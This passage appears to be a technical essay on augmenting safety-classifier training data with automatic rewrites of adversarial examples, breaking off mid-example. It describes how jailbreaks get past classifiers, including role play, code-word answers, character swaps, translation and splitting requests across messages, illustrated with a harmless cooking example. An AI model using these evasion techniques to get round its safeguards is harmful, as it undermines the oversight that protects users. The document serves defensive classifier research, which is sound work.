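# Surface variation of adversarial examples: does ten times more data help a safety classifier?

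## Safety classifiers, adversarial examples and kinds of variation

Companies that run chatbots on large language models train the models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a safety classifier in case that fails. The classifier is a second model that scores how harmful a text is and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. People who want harmful help look for texts that the classifier fails to block. An adversarial example is a harmful text that someone wrote or altered to get past the classifier, and that the classifier wrongly allows. Developers collect these examples to train the next version of the classifier. Collecting them takes skilled people many hours, so developers also have a machine reword each example they already have, perhaps ten times. How much a classifier can learn from the rewordings depends on what kind of variation they add and on which attacks people try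 later.

### Scores, positions and thresholds

A safety classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that the text is more likely to be harmful. Many current classifiers are language models. Meta's Llama Guard starts its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for local language use, derives a graded score from the probability of that first word.

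The classifier can check the guarded model's input, its output, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that checks both, built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the answer again after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through. Attackers later got past this design by having the model answer in code words, which look innocent without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaces both with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. Some guards also check the reasoning that certain models write out before they answer. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) covers prompts, reasoning and answers.

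Rewording an attack prompt to produce more examples gives an input classifier new text, but it gives an output classifier new text only if the model's answer also changes.

Wherever the classifier stands, its threshold trades one kind of error for another. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier passes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Suppose that a developer tries three thresholds on 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts. With invented counts, the result might be:

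| Threshold | Harmful texts passed | False negative rate | Harmless texts blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 of 200 | 40% | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 30 of 200 | 15% | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1,200 of 10,000 | 12% |

The misses fall from 80 to 6 between the first row and the last, although the classifier has learned nothing. A lower false negative rate after retraining is therefore evidence of learning only if the false positive rate has not changed.

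Harmful texts are also far rarer in use than in this test. If 100 of a million messages were harmful, the classifier would stop about 60 attacks and about 1,000 innocent messages at a threshold of 0.9, and 97 attacks and about 120,000 innocent messages at 0.1. No commercial service could block that many innocent messages, so developers tend to fix the false positive rate first and then catch as many attacks as they can at that rate. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within set limits. One limit was that false positives could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Their later classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals, and the final system of Cunningham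 and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two other ways to choose the threshold. One picks the threshold at which the two error rates have the smallest sum. In the table above, that rule would select 0.1 (3% plus 12%) over 0.5 (15% plus 1%), although 0.1 blocks twelve times as many harmless texts. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, which guarantees no misses, but only on the texts already collected. As a developer collects more examples, each one that scores lower than the rest lowers the threshold and raises the false positive rate. A miss rate is hard to interpret without its threshold and false positive rate, and *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends that deployers state the threshold along with the position of the filter.

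### Where adversarial examples come from

Red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find flaws. Red teams testing language models often look for jailbreaks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack that aims to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs. A jailbreak has to do more than an adversarial example, which only has to fool the classifier, because the model may still refuse or give a useless answer after the classifier has passed the prompt. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output from the guarded system. This rate can be much lower than the classifier's false negative rate on the same attempts.

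In adversarial training, developers find texts that the classifier gets wrong, add them to the training data with the correct label, retrain, and attack again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this method in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. They chose a deliberately low-stakes task, in which the classifier had to detect story continuations where a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote continuations that included an injury and could submit one once the classifier's score for it fell below 0.05. The researchers had people label the submissions, retrained the classifier, and had the contractors attack again with new methods. An unaided contractor needed 20 minutes on average to find an adversarial example against the first classifier and 44 minutes (95% confidence interval 31 to 67) against the last.

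Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the most promising defences, but warn that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ziegler and colleagues saw no such drop. Their classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injurious texts in an ordinary test set both before and after adversarial training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training against diverse attacks a standard but flawed defence, but grants that developers' efforts have made safeguards much harder to get round.

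That success also makes human-made adversarial examples scarce, because each new one takes longer to find as the classifier improves. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to test their prototype, and about 183 actively took part. These red teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, or roughly one for every 40 hours. Anthropic paid them $95,000. No report contained an attack that got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. The yield was even lower a year later. Cunningham and colleagues defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. Their red teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to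 all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

Attacks on AI systems are plentiful. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems. But an exploit against another system is an adversarial example for a given classifier only if that classifier also lets it through, and many will not meet that condition. Even in the Redwood project, some of the contractors' examples did not qualify. Labellers judged only 46% of the 1,492 hand-written examples in the training data to be injurious.

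### A ladder of variation

A seed is an original adversarial example, a variant is an automatic rewrite of a seed, and a transformation is a type of rewrite, such as paraphrase or translation. How much a variant differs from its seed greatly affects what a classifier can learn from it.

The rows below show the range of variation for a hypothetical classifier that must block every question about cooking. Someone gets a question past it with role play, a common attack strategy (the general method an attack uses, whatever its wording). The first row is the seed.

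| Change | Example | Surface variation? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | You are a ship's cook in a play. Tell the cabin boy how to bake bread. | – |
| Changed characters | You are a sh1p's cook in a play. Tell the cabin boy how to bake braed. | Yes |
| Changed words | You are a ship's chef in a drama. Tell the cabin boy how to make bread. | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Imagine a play in which you cook for a ship's crew, and explain bread-baking to the boy who helps you. | Yes |
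| Translation | Du bist Schiffskoch in einem Theaterstück. Erklär dem Schiffsjungen, wie man Brot backt. | Yes |
| Same strategy, new request | You are a ship's cook in a play. Tell the cabin boy how to make pea soup. | No |
| New strategy | What does yeast do to wet flour? (And, some messages later:) What would an hour in a hot oven do to it? | No |

Surface variation changes the wording, language or format of an attack but leaves its meaning and strategy unchanged. The first four changes are surface variation. The pea soup text keeps the strategy but makes a different request. When a developer generates many such attacks from one observed jailbreak, this is called proliferation. The last row changes the strategy by dropping the role play and splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces.

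The lower rungs come from an older literature on fooling text classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) sorts attacks into character, word and sentence level. It notes that a spell checker is an easy defence against character-level attacks, while word-level attacks are harder for people to notice and for algorithms to stop. The levels can overlap. For example, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) treats swapping synonyms as a simple way to produce some of the possible paraphrases.

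*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives some reason to think that surface variation still affects modern language models. It tested six guard models on paraphrases that kept the original meaning and measured how often the verdict flipped. Fewer than 1% of verdicts flipped when the model had been confident that the original was safe, but between 36% and 75% flipped when it had been confident that the original was unsafe. The second group of texts was probably small, since its rates include round numbers such as 50, 60 and 75%, and a flipped verdict shows inconsistency but not necessarily a missed attack. Still, the flips were concentrated where an attacker would want them, so a classifier has at least something to learn from surface variation.

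One complication in interpreting experiments with variants is that a rewrite may change the meaning. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) claims only that preserving the meaning will "mostly" guarantee the same label, and automatic rewriting is not guaranteed to preserve it. Human attackers may also change the meaning. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, some of the most successful red teamers rephrased harmful questions until they looked innocuous. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts to a model with no safety training and no classifier, only about 16% obtained a harmful answer. The researchers thought this was probably because the rephrasing had changed the meaning of the questions. A text changed in this way is no longer on the ladder's "paraphrase" rung, and arguably it should no longer count as a harmful example.

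A surface change can also be the attack itself. Vassilev and colleagues list symbol replacement, synonym swapping and translation into a less common language as jailbreak techniques. They work where a model's safety training never covered such text but its general training did. So the same transformation can be surface variation for one seed and a new strategy for another. Translation is surface variation if the German text above gets through because of the role play, but it is the strategy if a plain question about bread gets through only because it is in German. A developer who adds translations to the training data may therefore cover a new strategy without intending to, and an experiment that counts all translations as rewording will then overestimate how much rewording helps.

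### What "ten times more" and "help" can mean

Suppose that a developer holds 100 seeds which use five attack strategies between them. "Ten times more data" could mean any of the following:

- **Ten times more rows.** Nine variants of each seed bring the collection to 1,000 texts. It still contains 100 seeds and five strategies.
- **Ten times more seeds.** People write 900 new adversarial examples. At the 44 minutes apiece that Redwood's contractors needed at the end, this is 660 hours of work on a fairly easy task.
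- **Ten times more harmful examples.** This sounds like the first item, but the two come apart whenever rewriting removes the harm. Of the 12,514 machine paraphrases in Redwood's training data, labellers judged 21% to be injurious.
- **Ten times more strategies.** The developer would need 45 new ways of attacking, which nobody can produce to order.

"Diversity", meaning how different the training examples are from one another, is ambiguous in the same way. Paraphrases add diversity of wording, proliferation adds diversity of topic, and only new strategies add diversity of strategy.

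"Help" is also ambiguous. A retrained classifier might miss fewer rewordings of the old attacks, such as the ship's cook in a new phrasing. It might miss fewer new attacks that use a known strategy, such as a role play with a different cast and request. Or it might miss fewer attacks whose strategy was absent from the training data. This last case involves the largest distribution mismatch, which is the difference between the texts a classifier is trained on and those it classifies in use.

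The practical question for developers is how far the false negative rate would fall on each of these kinds of attack if they multiplied the rows by ten through surface variation alone, holding the seeds, the strategies and the false positive rate fixed. The drop could differ between kinds. For example, a classifier could learn to recognise all 100 seeds in any wording and any language and still miss an attack that uses a sixth strategy.

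## How variants are generated, filtered, labelled and balanced

Developers who multiply their adversarial examples by machine follow roughly the same procedure, though some skip steps or change the order:

1. Choose the seeds, and set some aside for testing.
2. Prompt a language model to rewrite each remaining seed several times.
3. Drop rewrites that barely differ from their seed or from one another.
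4. Optionally, keep only the rewrites that the current classifier still passes.
5. Check which of the remaining rewrites are still harmful, and label them accordingly.
6. Add harmless texts.
7. Set how much each class counts in training.
8. Retrain the classifier and choose a new threshold.

### Choosing seeds and prompting for rewrites

Each variant gets its seed's label, so a labelling error in a seed is repeated in every variant. If someone labels a harmless text as harmful and a model rewrites it ten times, the classifier trains on eleven wrong labels instead of one. Checking the seeds by hand takes less work than checking the variants, because there are a tenth as many.

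The seeds have to be split into training and test sets before they are rewritten. Otherwise variants of one seed can end up in both sets, and a classifier can do well on the test by remembering the seed. Ziegler and colleagues discovered after training that a bug had let 15 rewrites of validation texts into their training data, although these were too few to change the results. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which trains classifiers for Portuguese legal messages mostly on synthetic text, splits the seed material into four parts, so that memorising the phrasings in one part doesn't help on the others.

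*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), a data pipeline from the bank Capital One, required a language model to return four rewrites of each seed. The model received the seed, its category of harm and a list of permitted changes, which included synonyms, grammatical mistakes, a different tone or length, and irrelevant additions.

Models with safety training often refuse to write harmful variants. Rad and colleagues found Llama 3 less effective at writing malicious text and switched to Mixtral, an older model that refuses less often. The 2026 review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reports that synthetic abusive text often reflects the generator's safety limits, including a tendency to avoid some categories of harm. The gaps are probably largest in the worst categories, where a classifier most needs examples. A developer who looks only at the total number of variants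 will not notice them.

Even when the model complies, its harmful text may be tamer or more repetitive than what people write. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) used several models to write toxic sentences for training systems that rewrite toxic text as neutral text. Systems trained only on the synthetic sentences did significantly worse than those trained on human data. This result suggests a risk for safety classifiers but doesn't measure it, because the task was not classification and because rewriting a human seed preserves more of the original than writing from scratch.

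### Making the rewrites differ

Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, borrowed three methods for getting more varied paraphrases from crowdworkers. They first collected five paraphrases per seed with a plain prompt, then used those to build the prompts for a second round.

- **Taboo words.** A simple linear classifier finds the three words that best identify each class in the first round. The second prompt forbids them.
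- **Hints.** The second prompt shows the model three unusual paraphrases of the same seed as examples. "Unusual" means far from the class average in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.
- **Chaining.** The unusual paraphrases become the seeds for the second round.

Cegin and colleagues used news articles, reviews and spoken commands. On harmful text, each method could fail differently. The taboo words are those that best identify the class, so for the harmful class they are likely to be the words that carry the harm. For the invented classifier that must block cooking questions, they might be "cook", "bake" and "bread". The model could then produce a valuable variant, such as "In a play, you feed a ship's crew. Teach the cabin boy to turn flour into a loaf". It could also produce a harmless scene in which the cabin boy admires a loaf and nobody asks for instructions.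 Because Cegin and colleagues chose the taboo words for each class rather than each seed, some had little to do with the text the model was rewriting.

With chaining, the risk is instead that small changes in meaning can add up, since each round starts from the last round's output. Cegin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote progressively worse paraphrases when given their own output. With GPT-4, chaining also produced the most empty or garbled responses, about 5%, compared with about 1% for the open models. Hints keep variants closer to the original because the model still rewrites the seed directly. They were also the only one of the three methods that fairly consistently improved the classifiers trained on the output.

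A developer can also measure how similar each rewrite is to its seed and drop those that are too close. Rad and colleagues compared the embeddings of the two texts and sent the rewrite back if their similarity was above 0.85 (identical texts score 1). But similarity scores do not show which differences matter. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) gives the example of "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop", which receive a high similarity score on a common measure although they describe different purchases. A cap on similarity can therefore reject a faithful paraphrase and admit a text that has changed the request, and a stricter cap makes the label check that follows more important.

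### Keeping only what the classifier misses

Some developers discard rewrites that the classifier already blocks, because training on them seems to add little. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase each hand-written adversarial example until they had 5 to 10 paraphrases that their classifier did not block, and discarded the rest.

This filter selects hard examples, but it also selects rewrites that are no longer harmful, since a working classifier passes those too. Suppose a model produces 1,000 rewrites, 80% of which are still harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and passes 95% of the harmless ones. The last row of the table adds a label check that accepts 95% of the harmful texts and wrongly accepts 10% of the harmless ones.

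| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewrites | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Passed by the classifier | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Accepted by the label check | 76 | 19 | 80% |

If the developer skips the label check and gives every surviving rewrite its seed's label, 190 of the 270 new examples labelled harmful are harmless. Training on them would teach the classifier to block harmless text that resembles an attack. Even with the check, a fifth of the accepted texts have the wrong label. If the developer skipped the filter and applied the same check to all 1,000 rewrites, it would accept 760 harmful and 20 harmless texts, so under 3% of the labels would be wrong.

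The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. Let *h* be the share of rewrites that are still harmful, *m* the share of harmful rewrites that the classifier misses, and *s* the share of harmless ones that it passes. The harmful share after filtering is

*hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)*s*).

If the classifier caught 99% of the harmful rewrites instead of 90%, only 8 harmful texts would remain alongside the same 190 harmless ones, so 4% of the remaining texts would be harmful.

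This arithmetic helps to explain why labellers judged only 21% of Redwood's paraphrases to be injurious. At the invented error rates above, filtering would reduce the harmful share of a batch from 72% to 21%. Some of the hand-written examples also contained no injury to begin with. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 paraphrased badly.

Another way to select hard examples is by training loss, which measures how far the classifier's score is from the label. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a study from Apple, first discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable errors, a cutoff they describe as a rule of thumb. From the rest they kept those with above-average loss, which they called "hard but learnable". Discarding the highest-loss examples removes many wrong labels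 without a human check, but it must also remove some of the most valuable examples, because a blatant attack that the classifier confidently passes also has a very high loss, and loss alone cannot distinguish it from a wrong label.

### Training the rewriter against the classifier

Filtering discards most of the rewrites. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to produce texts that the classifier gets wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward, so the kind of text it learns to produce depends on how the reward is defined.

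Ilin and colleagues rewarded their generator only for raising the classifier's loss. The easiest way to do that is to write text that contradicts its intended label, and the generator soon produced unsafe text labelled safe and safe text labelled unsafe. Ziegler and colleagues had no automatic way to tell whether a text was injurious, so they rewarded text on which two differently trained classifiers disagreed. They wanted injurious texts that a classifier had wrongly allowed, but often got harmless texts that one had wrongly blocked. The generated texts also had little variety, and the researchers dropped the method.

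Kassem and Saad added a second term to protect the meaning. Their method, TPRL (targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning), gives a rewrite the reward

0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.5 × *MI*.

Here *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so the first term is high when the classifier is fooled. *MI*, or mutual implication, is the average of another model's scores for whether the original implies the rewrite and whether the rewrite implies the original. A separate penalty keeps the paraphraser close enough to its starting point that it doesn't write nonsense. After training, Kassem and Saad discard rewrites whose mutual implication is below 0.5.

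Because the reward adds the two terms, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. A faithful rewrite that the classifier still flags might have *p* = 0.9 and *MI* = 0.95, for a reward of about 0.53. A rewrite that is no longer harmful might have *p* = 0.05 and *MI* = 0.55, for a reward of 0.75, and it would pass the final filter. A faithful rewrite that the classifier misses would get the highest reward, 0.95 if both terms were that high. But when the paraphraser cannot find such a rewrite, it gets a higher reward for changing the meaning than for preserving it. Kassem and Saad list the single combined reward as a limitation of their method.

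They also had people check whether 100 rewritten film reviews kept their original sentiment. The original label still applied to 72% of the TPRL rewrites, against 51.5% and 32.2% for two older methods. The sample included only 36 TPRL rewrites, so the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 84%. TPRL rewrites averaged about 90% on mutual implication, the automatic score, across all datasets, which suggests that the score is too generous.

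TPRL also produced few usable texts. On average, it yielded 135 rewrites for a hate-speech dataset of 7,071 texts and 407 for an offensive-language dataset of 11,916. These may be enough to fix particular weaknesses, but they are far from a tenfold increase.

### Checking the labels

Cegin and colleagues checked half of their paraphrases by hand and found none that changed the label. There are at least two likely reasons why TPRL's rate was higher, at 28%. Cegin and colleagues did not select or reward paraphrases for fooling a classifier, which is the main reason paraphrases change meaning. Most of their labels were also less likely to change with rewording. A paraphrased sports report is still about sport, while a harmful request can become harmless if it loses one detail. A low rate of label change on ordinary text therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on filtered attacks.

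Human checkers also find adversarial texts hard to label. In Ziegler and colleagues' test data, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary texts and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Some texts that a classifier misses are borderline cases with no clearly correct label.

An automatic checker has to correctly judge some texts that the classifier gets wrong. Ziegler and colleagues argue that if a language model used as a generator could judge the texts better than their best classifier, developers could extract that judgement and use it as the new classifier. In practice, the checker can outperform the classifier because it can be much larger and slower than a model that has to screen every message. It is also given the seed and the seed's label, so it only has to decide whether two texts make the same request, which is easier. But if the checker has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will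 discard as harmless the harmful variants that the classifier misses, and the table's 95% acceptance rate will be far too optimistic.

Rad and colleagues tested whether checking rewrites is worthwhile. A language model scored each rewrite from 0 to 100 on whether the seed's label still applied and whether the requested change had been made. Rewrites that scored below 90 on either, or exceeded the similarity cap, went back to the generator with an explanation, up to five times. The researchers then trained classifiers to sort harmful texts into four categories. With 1,200 training texts per category, one classifier reached an F1 score (which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found) of 0.67 on the public dataset BeaverTails. Adding 1,200 checked rewrites per category raised it to 0.68, while adding the same number of unchecked rewrites lowered it to 0.63.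 In three other comparisons, unchecked rewrites did not lower F1, but checked rewrites gave scores 0.01 to 0.04 higher than unchecked ones.

The experiment is better evidence for checking rewrites in general than for checking their labels, because the same loop also enforced variety. Mixtral both wrote and judged the rewrites, so it probably missed some of its own mistakes. The scores are weak evidence of how many harmless texts such a classifier would block, because the task was to tell kinds of harm apart.

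*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a method for training guards on custom rules such as "never disclose an employee's location", uses a stricter check. One model argues for the intended label, and several others act as judges. A text enters the training data only if all the judges come to agree with the label. Otherwise, the generator revises the text based on their objections, and the system discards it after a set number of failures.

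A check that requires agreement can partly undo a filter that selects hard examples. In the published example, the rule concerned users who repeat the same message three times. A judge objected that three questions, one of which replaced "increase" with "decrease", might count as repetition. The revised text replaced one of the disputed questions with an unrelated one, which settled the label by removing what had made the case difficult.

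### The harmless side

Even when every harmful label is correct, using a model to rewrite only the harmful texts can mislead the classifier. *Legilimens* (2024), for instance, used a model to rewrite 20% of the unsafe prompts in its training data as jailbreaks. Language models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and a classifier trained on such data can lower its loss by treating those habits as a sign of harm. It would then block harmless messages that users had polished with a chatbot, while gaining little against attacks that people write by hand.

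The habits can be as simple as writing longer sentences. In Rad and colleagues' data, the accepted rewrites for BeaverTails averaged 26 words per sentence, against 14 in the originals. Sentence length did not reveal the label in their experiment because they rewrote every category. If they had rewritten only one of two classes, sentence length alone would have predicted the label well.

Guard models do pick up cues of this kind. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set that includes 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among them are labelled "unharmful". A second dataset was almost as lopsided. The study measured how strongly refusal phrases affected guards' verdicts on responses. For every guard trained on the two datasets, the effect was at least 10 percentage points larger than that of control text, and for one guard it was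 37.72% against 0.71%. The difference was at most 1.38 points for guards derived from a third dataset, whose developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses. The guards may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that more varied harmless examples weaken a shortcut.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found something similar in probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Malicious prompts and cleaned-up versions of them produced similar activity, and the probes had learned surface patterns instead of harm. When prompted directly, the language models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each test set correctly. A classifier can thus rely on surface patterns even when it is built on a model that can tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

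The usual remedy is to put both classes through the same rewriting model, with the same transformations in the same proportions, so that style carries no information about the label. A further step is to add harmless texts that are structured like attacks. *DACE* (2026) uses a model to rewrite ordinary harmless prompts so that they structurally resemble jailbreaks but contain no harmful intent, to find texts that a guard wrongly blocks. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic likewise used a written list of harmless content to generate the harmless half of the training data.

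The closest match to an attack is a harmless twin. For the cooking classifier, the twin of the original seed might be "You are a ship's carpenter in a play. Tell the cabin boy how to mend a mast." It has the same role play and sentence structure, so only the request can explain the difference in label. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) made similar pairs by having a language model remove the hate from hateful messages and keep the rest of the content. Twins also need a label check, because if the rewriting leaves some of the harm in place, the classifier learns to pass attacks, which is usually the worse error.

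Developers can test a dataset for shortcuts before they train a classifier on it. *Narrow Decision Models* trains a simple model on surface features alone, such as length or the presence of a phrase. The dataset passes only if this model predicts the real labels no better than shuffled ones. The researchers also plant an artificial cue to check that the test detects it. *Fence* (2026) uses a second language model to distinguish synthetic texts from real ones, and adjusts the generator in response. If that model can easily tell them apart, a safety classifier could probably learn to do so too.

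### Weights, retraining and the threshold

Multiplying the harmful examples also makes harm look more common. If a developer has 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts and copies each harmful text until there are 1,000, the copies add no new information, but the odds that a training text is harmful rise from 1:100 to 1:10. A classifier whose scores match the frequencies in its training data will then give every text ten times the odds of being harmful. A text that used to score 0.1, or odds of 1:9, will have odds of 10:9 and score about 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier will now block that text, just as if the developer had lowered the threshold.

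Giving each of the ten copies a tenth of the weight cancels this effect. Variants can be weighted the same way, which preserves the original balance between classes and between seeds. Some imbalance may be worth correcting. Ziegler and colleagues repeated their injurious texts up to five times because harmless ones were far more common, and a preliminary experiment suggested a benefit, though it was not statistically significant. When they repeated the adversarial examples a further three to five times, the effect was close to zero. Mazza and Levi avoid class imbalance by generating equal numbers of texts for each label.

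Whatever the weights, retraining can shift a classifier's scores, so the old threshold may block a different set of texts. Ilin and colleagues retrained a small guard on 10,000 generated examples and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds, rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The F1 score, which depends on a single threshold, fell from 0.686 to 0.572. The guard had become better at ranking the texts but worse at deciding which to block, most likely because its scores had moved relative to the threshold. A developer who looked only at the F1 score would have rejected the retrained guard despite its better ranking.

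## How much ten variants of one example can teach

An exact copy of a seed adds no information to the training data, a new adversarial example written by a person can add a lot, and variants fall somewhere in between. Variants mostly repeat what the classifier could already learn from the seed, which is that this request, made with this strategy, is harmful. But they can also break accidental links between particular words and the label. If every harmful text in the training data happens to begin with "Imagine", the classifier may treat that word as a sign of harm until it is trained on the same attacks with other openings.

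### Counting repeated information

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they sample people in groups. They learn less about a country's schools from ten pupils in one class than from one pupil in each of ten classes, because classmates share a teacher. The effective sample size of a set of related examples is the number of independent examples that would provide as much information.

Suppose that a developer has *n* seeds and turns each into a family of *m* texts, counting the seed itself. The developer wants to estimate an average over all attacks of this kind, such as the average score that the current classifier gives them. Each text's score differs from that average partly because of things the whole family shares, such as the request, and partly because of its own wording. Let *r* be the share of the variance that comes from what the family shares. If the total variance is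 1, the shared part has variance *r* and the wording part has variance 1 − *r*. The developer's average includes *n* independent shared parts but *nm* independent wording parts, so its variance is

*r*/*n* + (1 − *r*)/(*nm*) = (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/(*nm*).

An average of *N* independent texts would have variance 1/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*N* = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

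Statisticians call *r* the intra-cluster correlation, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines in the same way, and they call the denominator the design effect. For 1,000 seeds, the formula gives these effective sample sizes:

| *r* | 2 texts per seed | 10 texts per seed | 100 texts per seed | Unlimited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,111 | 1,220 | 1,247 | 1,250 |
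| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,818 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,818 | 5,263 | 9,174 | 10,000 |

The last column gives *n*/*r*, the limit that the effective sample size approaches as *m* grows. At *r* = 0.8, rewriting can add at most the equivalent of 250 new seeds, and the first rewrite of each seed already provides 111 of those. At *r* = 1 the limit is *n*, so rewriting adds nothing. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* likewise notes that if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one.

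According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values of *r* in practice are between 0 and 0.2. *r* is probably much higher for paraphrases of one seed, because they make the same request with the same strategy, whereas classmates are different people.

The value of ten variants also depends on what the classifier has to learn. A paraphrase may well replace the word "bake", so for learning how much that word matters, *r* is low and ten variants can count as several examples. But a faithful paraphrase never changes whether a text uses role play, so for learning about role play, *r* is 1 and the ten variants count as one example.

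Seeds that use the same strategy are related too. The developer from the first section has 100 seeds that use five strategies. Suppose the strategy accounts for 30% of the variance, the request and other features of the seed for 50%, and the wording for 20%. The variance of the average is then 0.3 divided by the number of strategies, plus 0.5 divided by the number of seeds, plus 0.2 divided by the number of texts.

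| Collection | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 100 seeds, 5 strategies | 14.9 |
| The same, with nine rewrites of each seed | 15.3 |
| 1,000 seeds, 5 strategies | 16.5 |
| 100 seeds, 10 strategies | 27.0 |

With these invented shares, five new strategies help far more than 900 rewrites or even 900 new seeds. The calculation is also optimistic, because it treats the five strategies as a random sample of those attackers will use. Real attackers may choose a strategy because the training data lacks it.

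### From sample size to error rate

A learning curve describes how a classifier's error falls as its training data grows. Suppose that, at a fixed false positive rate, the false negative rate is proportional to *n* to the power −0.3, where *n* is the number of independent training examples. Ten times as much independent data would then multiply the false negative rate by 10 to the power −0.3, or about 0.5. Families of ten texts at *r* = 0.8 raise the effective sample size by a factor of only 1.22, which multiplies the false negative rate by 0.94. If the classifier missed 20% of attacks before, it would miss 10% with ten times as many seeds and 18.8% with families of ten built from the same seeds. With families of ten at lower values of *r*, it would miss 16.7% at *r* = 0.5 and 12.2% at *r* = 0.1.

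The exponent is invented, but the curve's general shape is realistic. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) found that curves of the form *ax*^(−*c*) + *b* closely matched the accuracy of image classifiers trained on *x* images. The constant *b* is the limit that accuracy approaches as more data of the same kind is added. The example omits *b*, so it probably overstates how much new seeds can help.

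Using the effective sample size in a learning curve is also only an analogy. The formula is exact for estimating an average, such as a test score, from families whose members are all equally correlated. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once an analysis accounts for repeated sampling of the same item, which means the effective sample size can be less than a ninth of the number of rows. Training a classifier is more complicated than averaging, because one text close to the boundary between harmful and harmless can matter more than hundreds that the classifier already scores correctly, whichever seeds they came from.

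Geiping and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without random alterations such as crops, flips and colour changes, on training sets of many sizes. They then calculated how many more real images a classifier trained without alterations would need to match one trained with them. At 50,000 images, the policy with the widest range of alterations helped as much as about 100,000 extra images. That triples the effective sample size, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.33 in the formula with unlimited variants. Most of the gain came from the first few altered versions of each image, as the formula would predict.

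Two of their other results do not fit the formula, under which, for a given *r*, variants multiply the effective sample size by the same factor however many seeds there are. In the experiment, the widest policy helped less as the number of real images grew, because many of its altered images did not look like real ones. Mirror images alone helped less at first but were still useful at 350,000 images. A developer with a few hundred adversarial examples is at the small end of this range, where varied but imperfect rewrites are most likely to help.

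The formula also failed when Geiping and colleagues tested the classifiers on corrupted images, where the altered training images were worth more than almost any number of additional ordinary ones. The ceiling *n*/*r* assumes that the texts a classifier receives in use resemble the seeds. If attackers start to reword their prompts much more heavily than in the seeds, variants that imitate the rewording could be worth more than the ceiling allows.

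### Breaking accidental links

A toy classifier can show which mistakes paraphrases correct. It gives each word a weight, equal to the share of harmful training texts that contain the word minus the share of harmless ones that do. It adds up the weights of the words in a text and blocks the text if the total is above 0. As before, questions about cooking count as harmful, and "cabin boy" counts as one word. The training data consists of four texts:

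- Harmful: "Tell the cabin boy how to bake bread."
- Harmful: "Tell the cabin boy how to bake pies."
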